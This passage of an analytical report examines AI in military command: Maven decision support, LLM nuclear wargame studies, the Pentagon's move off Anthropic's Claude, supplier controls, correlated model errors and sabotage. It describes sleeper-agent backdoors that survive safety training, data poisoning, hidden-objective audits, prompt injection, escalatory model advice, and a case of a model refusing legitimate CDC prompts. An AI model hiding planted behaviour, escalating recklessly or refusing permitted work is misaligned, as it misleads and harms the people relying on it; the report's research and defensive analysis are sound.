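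Kamien argues that contractors own these definitions in American command platforms and can change them without notice. In his example, a vendor has set the threshold for "pre-crisis signaling" to suit one region and one adversary. A different adversary then moves its forces in a way that an experienced analyst recognises as preparation for an attack, but the platform shows no warning. The analyst can object, but because the definitions are proprietary, she can't show the commander where the software's assumptions differ from her judgment. The commander then has to choose between her view and the display that everyone else in the room is looking at.

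Kamien adds that AI coding tools can make this worse. A tool that tidies up a program may merge two thresholds or rename a category to make the code cleaner, without accounting for what the terms mean in military doctrine. Kamien discloses that he runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming products to national-security customers. He gives no documented case of a wrong decision caused by a vendor's category, and accounts of who owns which parts of Maven conflict, as the first section explained. His mechanism is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on who owns the software, because a badly chosen threshold written by a government office would hide the same troop movement.

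The way a program ranks options can also shape the commander's choice. Suppose the staff has three ways to deal with the launcher: a drone overhead could fire in four minutes, a jet with a smaller bomb could arrive in fifteen, or the staff could wait until the lorry leaves the farm. A list ordered by time to strike would put the drone first, while one that gave more weight to the danger to the farmhouse would put the jet first. Waiting might not appear at all, because the program pairs targets with weapons and waiting uses none. The commander could still choose to wait, but would have to think of it unprompted, with other targets in the queue. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow. By that point, the software has already treated the observation as a problem that calls for a strike.

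A language model also shapes decisions in a less visible way. When it condenses forty reports into a page, it determines which of their doubts reach the reader. An officer who disagrees with a ranking can still look at the lower-ranked items, but someone reading only a summary can't see what the model left out.

### What crisis simulations have found

Researchers have used simulated crises to test what language models advise. The most widely reported study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time,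 and a rule simulating accidents occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. No model ever made a concession, even a symbolic one, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind.

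GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended war games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. The result is still a concern for a command system that attaches a time to every option, because a model that seems cautious in tests without a deadline might advise differently when staff tell it that a launcher will move in ten minutes.

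The scenarios behind the 95% figure pushed towards conflict, and in some of them the instructions told one side that its opportunity might not come again, so the figure does not estimate what would happen in a real crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates with a different design. The team, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, put 151 scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. No model chose nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time. These were single decisions with no opponent to provoke the next one, which probably explains much of the difference from Payne's games.

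For a staff officer, the more worrying result may be how inconsistent the answers were. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, so an officer who asks once gets a confident recommendation and no hint that a second try might have produced another. The answers also varied with the setting and wording. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three were more likely to choose them when the prompt stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, coercive framing made all eight models tested more escalatory, while an appeal to norms had the opposite effect. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike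 far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to drawing conclusions about war from such games. They argue that a wargame is a way to study how people judge and argue under pressure, so a game without people yields information only about the models. They also suggest that the models are aggressive because their training material contains very little about how leaders back down. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it.

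Wargames played by AI models can't predict how a human crisis would go, because the models have no cabinet, allies or generals to question their decisions. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame in which AI simulated an adversary of NATO in the Arctic, likewise concluded that such systems need leadership dynamics and institutional constraints to behave realistically. But the games do provide information about the models, which matters when a staff consults one, because its tendencies affect the advice the commander receives. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame without nuclear options in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use, but none of these experiments tests whether a human with that control would resist bad advice from a model.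 Testing that would require games with human commanders, some advised by a model and some not.

### Intelligence and command in one system

States have good reasons to use one system for both intelligence and command despite the risks. A mobile launcher may stay put for twenty minutes. If an analyst takes five minutes to identify it, a second office takes ten to enter it in another system, and a third takes ten to find an aircraft, the launcher will have gone before anyone can approve a strike. According to Croxton, Stanley describes the aim as a "golden thread" of data running from the sensors to the decision and the action. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) describes Maven as an emerging common interface for the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors, weapons and decision-makers of all the services.

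Shared context can also prevent mistakes. If a school bus stops beside the launcher, the officer about to order the strike can see it on the screen where the analyst marked it, instead of reading about it in a message twenty minutes later. The planner can look up why the analyst was only fairly sure that the target was a launcher. Such doubt often gets lost when a report passes through several offices, and "probably a launcher" becomes "launcher".

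Separate offices slowed command, but they also allowed one staff to challenge another. An intelligence staff with its own sources and its own chief could tell the operations staff that it didn't believe an assessment. In a combined system, the analyst, the planner and the lawyer may still hold separate posts, but they look at the same map and may read the same model's summary. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the first assessment is wrong for 100 of 1,000 targets. A second office that works from the raw material and catches 80% of the errors would let 20 mistaken targets through. If it reads only the summary, it might catch 20% of the errors and let 80 through. In both cases, every strike would have two human approvals on record.

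## Why militaries come to depend on one supplier and what the supplier controls

A platform that combines intelligence and command can use models from several companies. In March 2026, however, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. This probably resulted from a series of decisions that each looked sensible at the time, and much the same would have happened if another company had arrived first.

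### How the first model gets ahead

Few companies can train a frontier model, because it takes vast computing power and researchers who are hard to hire. The Pentagon's realistic choices were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Getting any of their models onto a secret network takes a long time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. That clearance covers the company, and each new Claude model also goes through security testing and evaluation by cloud providers and the Pentagon before anyone may use it in operations. A rival with an equally good model could easily be a year behind.

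The head start then tends to grow, because users build tools around the model and report what it does badly, and the company trains the next version with those complaints in mind. A Pentagon official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because the other companies were behind in specialised government uses. The other companies' models were then running only in unclassified settings, so some of the gap may have come from those companies' inexperience with such work.

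Software also comes to depend on a particular model. For example, one tool might instruct the model to summarize each intercept in five fields, with any doubts in the fifth. Another program might read the fifth field and mark doubtful reports in yellow on a map. A new model might write better summaries but put the doubts in the first field. The yellow marks would then disappear without an error message, and every report on the staff's map would look certain. So whenever the model changes, someone has to retest every tool and rewrite instructions that colleagues had tuned to the old model by trial and error.

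Connecting systems through a common platform also makes a military more dependent on the platform's supplier. If engineers join every pair of n systems directly, they need n(n − 1)/2 links, or 190 for 20 systems. If they connect each system only to a central hub, they need 20. Adding a twenty-first system takes 20 new links in the first arrangement and one in the second. This count favours the hub by treating all links as equally hard to build, but the difference is so large that almost any organisation would choose the hub. Replacing the hub later means redoing all 20 links while the people who rely on them keep working.

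Economists call this dependence lock-in. A customer stays with its supplier because it would lose too much time, money or capability by switching. Lock-in is usually hard to measure because locked-in customers don't leave, so nobody finds out how much they would have lost.

### The removal of Claude from classified systems

The only large natural experiment on military dependence on one AI supplier came in 2026, when the Pentagon left Anthropic. The company had refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. One federal court struck down the designation in August, and another upheld it in September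 under a different law.

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News, which obtained her memo, reported that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative.

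Few people involved expected replacing Claude to be easy. A senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff and contractors who thought Claude was better than the alternatives. Some delayed the switch, and others prepared to return to Claude because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle. Users quoted in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* said most of that time would go to retraining tools, rebuilding integrations and revalidating systems that relied on Claude, and less to buying a substitute.

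Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, according to the California court. Many of these agencies had probably been using Claude as a chatbot, which an administrator can switch off in an afternoon. A model is much harder to remove when many other programs call it.

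The military's 180 days ran out at the start of September. On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his claim that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both.

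Michael was defending a policy he had helped to make, and he gave no measurements. It isn't clear what the 90% refers to. If it is a share of systems, a small translation tool counts as much as a planning tool that a whole headquarters depends on, and the last 10% may well contain the hardest cases. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the 18-month forecast unless he was badly wrong about the rest.

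About eight months after the designation, MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". On 26 October, Toh and Mullins still thought it far from clear that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology or found an adequate replacement. They linked to two reports of a struggle to remove Claude from critical systems, but both date from March, when the removal had barely begun, so they are weak evidence about October. Their doubt about the replacement is harder to dismiss, because there seems to be no public comparison of the work done before and after the change. It is also unclear whether the spokesperson's statement covers the NSA's use of Mythos.

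The Pentagon probably moved nearly all of its classified work in seven or eight months. It had advantages that another customer might lack. The president had ordered the change, rival companies wanted the business, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. Claude also kept running throughout the move, including during the war with Iran. If Claude had stopped working on 27 February, commanders would have had no tested substitute for months.

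### Changing the model and changing the platform

Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", well before the rest. Maven is the system closest to combat, so one might have expected it to change last. Its priority may partly explain why it moved early. The platform's design probably helped too, because Palantir's software sits between the model and the tools that staff use. Engineers can connect a new model to that software once, though they still have to test the tools that depend on it. Where a contractor had built Claude directly into a separate program, somebody had to find that program and modify it.

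Nobody tried to remove Palantir, and Maven kept spreading through the forces in the same months. As a result, the military became less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on Palantir, which owns the layer above Claude. Replacing that layer would mean reconnecting the data feeds, rebuilding the small applications that units have built, and retraining the people who use them. The experience with Claude is no basis for estimating how long this would take. Toh and Mullins argue that the military has in some cases become so reliant on one vendor that it can hardly choose a better or safer platform. They link to the case of a Navy cloud that couldn't leave Microsoft's Azure without a rebuild.

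One official's complaint to Vincent suggests that much of a model's usefulness depends on the tools and data it can access. The official, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes with it equals four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the lack of connections on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, where users couldn't build agents or give the model access to their email. Claude would have drawn most of the same complaints if it had been on that portal with the same restrictions.

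### What the supplier can still control after delivery

A supplier's power over its model depends heavily on where the model runs. When the model runs as a fixed copy inside a secure government environment, as Claude Gov does, the supplier keeps only some of its controls.

| Control point | Supplier runs the model on its own service | Fixed copy on an isolated government network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Supplier shapes what the model knows and how it behaves | Survives, because the results are in the weights |
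| Refusals | Model declines some requests, and separate filters can block others | Trained refusals survive; the supplier can't operate the filters |
| Updates | Supplier can change the model when it likes | Supplier can't alter the copy but can withhold the next one |
| Usage terms | Contract, backed by monitoring and the power to cut off service | Contract only |
| Cloud access | Supplier can close the account | Passes to whoever runs the secure cloud |
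| Support staff | Supplier assigns and withdraws them | Supplier can withdraw them; the government decides whom to admit |
| Logs | Supplier may be able to read prompts and answers | Stay inside the government environment |
| Pricing | Supplier can raise the price as the contract allows | Survives when the licence or the model needs renewing |

The evidence for the right-hand column comes mainly from the litigation. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

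Anthropic answered that it had no way to do any of this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had "backed away" from the claim about backdoor access and that Anthropic "undisputedly" had no such access. The company cannot reach, change or shut down a deployed model, and it cannot see what the military asks. The evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own witnesses, which would normally be a reason for caution. But the Pentagon and its contractors, which run the systems and had every incentive to produce contrary evidence, did not rebut it.

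A deployed model stays the same because answering a question doesn't change its weights, the numbers the computer uses to calculate a reply. Anthropic also can't patch Claude the way a phone maker patches a phone. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the government tests the new one before use. A fixed copy can still become less useful, since an enemy will adopt new equipment and slang that the model has never seen. This problem is much milder than the one in Michael's memo, and the military would have it with any supplier.

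Once the copy is in place, the supplier's most important control is that it trained the model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that the company can influence the military's models only before operational deployment, which concedes that it can influence them at that stage. The appeals court in Washington relied on this. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates.

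The two courts' accounts differ less than their verdicts. Anthropic can offer a replacement model, but the California record shows that the Pentagon has to test and accept it. The remaining danger is that testers will miss a fault, whether the supplier put it in or nobody intended it. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and human results, so they could miss a fault that appears only in an unusual situation. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, replacing it with ChatGPT and Grok did not remove the risk.

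Refusals come from two sources. A model can learn during training to decline certain requests, and this behavior is part of its weights. The commercial version of Claude also has separate safeguards that monitor conversations and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. In the main example of refusals obstructing government work, the commercial model declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that anyone had intended it. If an agency on an isolated network found such a refusal after deployment, it would have to wait for a new model or use a different one.

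Anthropic's usage terms were looser than one might assume from the public dispute. By January 2026 they allowed the military's platform partners to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The two remaining prohibitions were legally binding, but no technical controls enforced them. If an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could not have detected this directly. It would have had to learn of the breach from a leak, a journalist or a partner company, and then go to court or refuse further business.

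Controlling access to the cloud still gives a supplier power after the model moves to an isolated network. Anthropic couldn't cut the military off, but the government still needed Amazon and Palantir to keep the computers and software working. A state that wants to end this dependence has to own the machines and employ people who can run them.

Support staff give a supplier some influence, though it takes effect more slowly. Michael argued in a later declaration that Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. Anthropic replied that its cleared engineers could enter a military system only if the Pentagon admitted them, and would work there under Pentagon supervision. The company could presumably withdraw those engineers, which wouldn't stop the model but might leave nobody on hand who understood an unusual failure.

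Raising the price of the next model likewise doesn't affect the copy already in use, provided the licence still runs. The customer can refuse to pay and keep the old version, but frontier models improve every few months, so the old version may not be good enough for long. Withholding the next model is therefore probably the strongest control a supplier keeps over a fixed copy, though it takes months to have an effect.

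All this applies to Claude Gov as the courts described it. Suppliers may deliver other models to the government differently, and if a model runs on its supplier's own servers, the supplier keeps all the controls in the middle column.

### Starlink and Microsoft

Two earlier cases show what suppliers can do when a military depends on a live service. Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's forces after the Russian invasion of February 2022. They used it to talk to each other, fly drones and direct artillery. The users owned the terminals, but these were useless without SpaceX's satellites, and the company could decide where the service worked.

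People often confuse two episodes from 2022. The first concerned Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones guided through Starlink, and Musk refused a request to provide coverage there. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had switched the service off during the attack. Isaacson then corrected this, because coverage near Crimea had not been on.

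The second case was around Kherson in southern Ukraine at the end of September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region. Troops lost communications, drones lost their links, and a Ukrainian official said that an attempt to encircle the town of Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX disputed the report. If the report is accurate, this was a much more serious act than the one over Crimea, because soldiers lost a service they were already using in battle, apparently without warning, whereas Ukraine's planners in the Crimean case lacked one they had hoped to get.

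In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It said that its review had relied on its own business records, such as those on storage use, and that it had not read the customer's data. A supplier may therefore learn something about a customer's work from these records even if it can't see the content.

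Microsoft's decision had a limited effect. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft shut off the services, so the unit apparently kept the recordings. The case also suggests that large-scale storage can be easier to move than the connected tools around a model, though an intelligence unit with its own engineers is hardly a typical customer.

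Anthropic had no connection to Claude Gov that it could cut, so it was technically unable to do what Musk allegedly ordered or what Microsoft decided to do. In this respect the Pentagon was safer than Ukraine, even though the Pentagon described its supplier as hostile and Ukraine's had rushed to help.

### Whether a supplier's refusal is a danger or a check

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael was more specific, saying that Anthropic's leaders told a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role, and the California court found no evidence that it had sought any restriction on operational decisions apart from its usage terms. Even if the company meant the phone call as a concession, an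 officer would have reason to object. Planners at least know what to expect from a flat prohibition, but if exceptions are possible, an urgent decision may depend on a company executive whose answer nobody knows in advance.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that suppliers in general create uncertainty in operations when they reserve control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier takes on a critical task and keeps a say in how the military performs it. Another argument for this position concerns democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove the head of an AI company.

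Anthropic's case for its limits rested partly on technical knowledge. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the company that trained and tested a model may well know its faults better than the customer does. On surveillance, he instead wrote that AI makes things possible that existing law was "not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it appears to. The Pentagon replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited. If that is true, the two clauses would have added little restriction, but Anthropic had a good reason to insist on them if the Pentagon was wrong.

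However, a supplier's refusal is an unreliable check on government. It depends on the views of a few executives, who can change their minds or sell the company. The freedom that let Microsoft act against mass surveillance also let Musk, if Reuters is right, cut communications during an offensive. A refusal also fails if a competitor agrees to do the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and within months the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to them.

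A supplier's refusal restrains a government only if the supplier is hard to replace, which is also when a refusal can do the most harm in a war. A military that can change models in a week has little to fear from a supplier and little reason to listen to it, so anyone who wants suppliers to be a strong check has to accept some military dependence on them.

The trade-off is less severe when the supplier states in advance what it will refuse. Anthropic stated its limits in a contract, the Pentagon accepted them for more than a year, and Amodei said he knew of no operation that they had obstructed. A military can plan around such limits or buy from another supplier before it needs the forbidden use, which it can't do if the service disappears during an attack. Running a fixed copy of the model on an isolated network prevents the supplier from cutting off service this way, but the military could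 then break the terms for months before the supplier found out.

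## Shared errors, sabotage and theft

Even if a supplier delivers everything it promised, its model can leave a military exposed because everyone who relies on the model shares its mistakes. In a hypothetical case, a listening post records a farmer asking for pipes to arrive before dawn. "Pipes" is slang for rockets in much of the war reporting in the model's training data, so the model translates the call as a request for rockets. The analyst reports a rocket delivery. The planner asks the same model how to stop the delivery and gets several sensible answers. A lawyer asks it whether the evidence supports a strike, and the model again interprets "pipes" as rockets. All three people approve a plan that would attack an irrigation system, because they relied on the same mistranslation.

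Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault affects many users or systems at once because they share a component. Human staffs make mistakes too, but two linguists from different towns would probably not both misunderstand this word. A shared model will also repeat the mistake in every headquarters that intercepts a similar call, and an enemy who notices the pattern can exploit it.

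### What another check is worth

Suppose two checkers each miss a fraction p of the errors that reach them. Let r be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The p² term is the rate of joint misses that chance alone would produce. The total rate of joint misses can't exceed p, so shared weaknesses can add at most p − p², or p(1 − p), and r is the fraction of this maximum they add.

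If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.25% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, about 2.6% do, roughly ten times as many. The chance that one checker misses an error the other has missed is p + r(1 − p), where p is the miss rate and r is the correlation. Here that chance is 52.5%, so a checker who catches 95% of all errors would catch less than half of those the other missed.

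### How often models from different companies make the same mistakes

A military can try to lower r by having another company's model check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design, so a military that picks two highly accurate models may get a less independent check.

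*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also found shared errors when GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives about 7.4 for judges who are wrong 8% of the time. In a wider comparison of six frontier models, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini, so changing company made almost no difference to the correlation.

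Using a model from another company reduced shared errors more in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which tested small open models on questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for models from different developers. The table applies these correlations to two checkers that each miss 5% of errors.

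| Correlation | Pair it comes from | Both miss | Errors passed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checkers | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.40 | Small models from different developers (Begin and colleagues) | 2.2% | 215 |
| 0.56 | GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 2.9% | 291 |
| 0.68 | Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 3.5% | 348 |
| 1 | Checkers with identical misses | 5% | 500 |

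These correlations come from quizzes and from judging chatbot answers, so the table can't predict error rates in a targeting cell, but it does give a sense of scale. Replacing copies of one model with models from different developers removes a bit over a third of the shared misses, while full independence would remove more than nine tenths. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, got a similar result for software by having models write several versions of the same program. Combining versions from different models gave 43 to 44% of the reliability gain that independence would give, and combining versions from a single model gave less than 30%.

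Adding more models runs into diminishing returns. If n models have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, which is not far from what an analyst does with two reports. Their average correlation of 0.39 made them worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of further models with that correlation could have raised the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Human annotators came out at 5.8 on the same measure, though the "correct" answers were themselves a human majority, which may flatter the humans.

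Voting among models or switching between them cannot correct an error that every model makes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17. That is about 5%, more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models, although 17 cases is a small sample.

Models tend to get hard questions wrong, so part of this correlation might reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than flaws the models share. Kohli and Hossain et al. each tried to correct for difficulty, and most of the dependence remained. The cause matters little to a commander, because an error that passes both checks is equally harmful either way.

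In the study closest to intelligence work, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the chances of 568 world events whose outcomes were known. The correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. A staff that consulted all three about an enemy attack might take their agreement as confirmation when it was partly the result of this shared bias. However, the models are now old, and an outcome that surprises everybody will make any well-informed forecasters wrong in the same direction.

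There is some evidence against all this. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of worse-performing models averaged 0.90. That test measured how far answers strayed from a standard, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the others, but they suggest that some pairs are much more independent than the average. Looking for a way to find such pairs, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to measure how much structure the texts of 38 models had in common. The least similar pairs had about half as much shared failure, beyond chance, as the most similar pairs.

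So a second supplier is worth having as a check on errors, provided the military measures how often the two models fail together on its own tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence and that customers should repeat the measurement after every update. A staff would probably gain more by sending every disagreement between the two models to a person with the original recording than by letting the models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%. In the case of the farmer, even sending disagreements to a person would work only if the second model knew about irrigation.

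### Sabotage and the limits of detection

A saboteur tries to cause a common-mode failure on purpose. Someone could tamper with the data from which a model learns, put a malicious change into an update, or feed misleading material to a sound model. An insider at the supplier, the cloud company or the military could help with any of these. (Later sections deal with sabotage as a strategy of rival states and with hidden loyalties, in which a model secretly serves a particular person or group.)

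Attackers can tamper with training data because much of it comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that a few hundred planted documents could give a model a hidden fault, and that the number needed barely rose with model size. Their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, and the fault only made it produce gibberish, which any user would notice. A fault that made a model overlook one type of missile launcher would be harder to plant, but users would be much less likely to notice it.

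Ordinary testing may miss such a fault because the model behaves well until a particular cue appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models of this kind and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Some of the training taught the models to hide it better. Anthropic researchers later showed that a simple test on a model's internal activity could often detect when one of these models was about to misbehave. However, a military inspecting a purchased model would not know what had been planted in it, as these researchers did.

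Detection also depends on how much access the inspector has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, and the team that could only query the model did not. A customer that receives a finished model may have the weights but not the training data, which the supplier usually keeps private.

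In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare verifying AI with nuclear inspection. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement exists for AI, and that attempts to read a model's inner workings don't yet produce proof that experts on both sides would accept. A clean test result therefore lowers the probability of sabotage but doesn't rule it out.

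Malicious updates are an older problem. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid code in an update to SolarWinds' network software. About 18,000 customers installed it, including American government agencies, and nobody noticed the code for months. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, which confirmed its source but didn't guarantee that it was safe. A fixed copy like Claude Gov is safer against such attacks, provided the government's tests of each replacement catch any malicious code.

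An adversary can feed the system misleading inputs without any access to its supplier. Armies have used dummy tanks for generations, and a dummy that fools one copy of a vision model will probably fool every other copy. Language models have a newer weakness, which is that they can follow text inside a document as if it were an instruction from the user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that this problem may never be fully solved. An intelligence service cannot easily avoid it, because it has to read what its enemies write. The best protection is probably to check one kind of source against another, such as a photograph against a radar image.

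The usual precautions against insiders are access logs and a rule that two people must approve a change. These make tampering riskier for the insider, but a log of who changed the training data doesn't show whether the change was harmful. Even after a failure, investigators may struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake. If a model fails to detect launchers in one valley, somebody may have tampered with it, or its training data may have included too few pictures of valleys.

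### What a thief gains from stolen weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the supplier's contract, monitoring or separate filters, and can retrain it to refuse less. A state whose own models are weaker also gains the difference in capability. China's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in the July 2026 test of simulated network attacks, and stolen weights could close that gap immediately.

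A stolen copy also helps with sabotage. If the rival knows that an opposing headquarters uses the model, it can test decoys and false messages on its own copy until it finds some that work, without the victim seeing the failed attempts.

A stolen copy of a military model contains none of the reports that analysts have shown it, because its weights stay fixed in use. The thief also doesn't get Maven's data feeds, its map or the tools that staff have built on the platform. A small team of hackers could probably run the copy on a few servers, but reading a whole population's messages, or serving 100,000 staff, takes large data centres. The copy also becomes outdated, and the thief may not know how to train its successor.

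That know-how can leak as well. A follow-up report from RAND, an American research organisation, describes it as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND considers it harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep on a few secure servers, but not impossible to protect.

### How well the laboratories protect their weights

The usual yardstick is the set of five security levels (SLs) in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level should be able to stop.

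| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those states |

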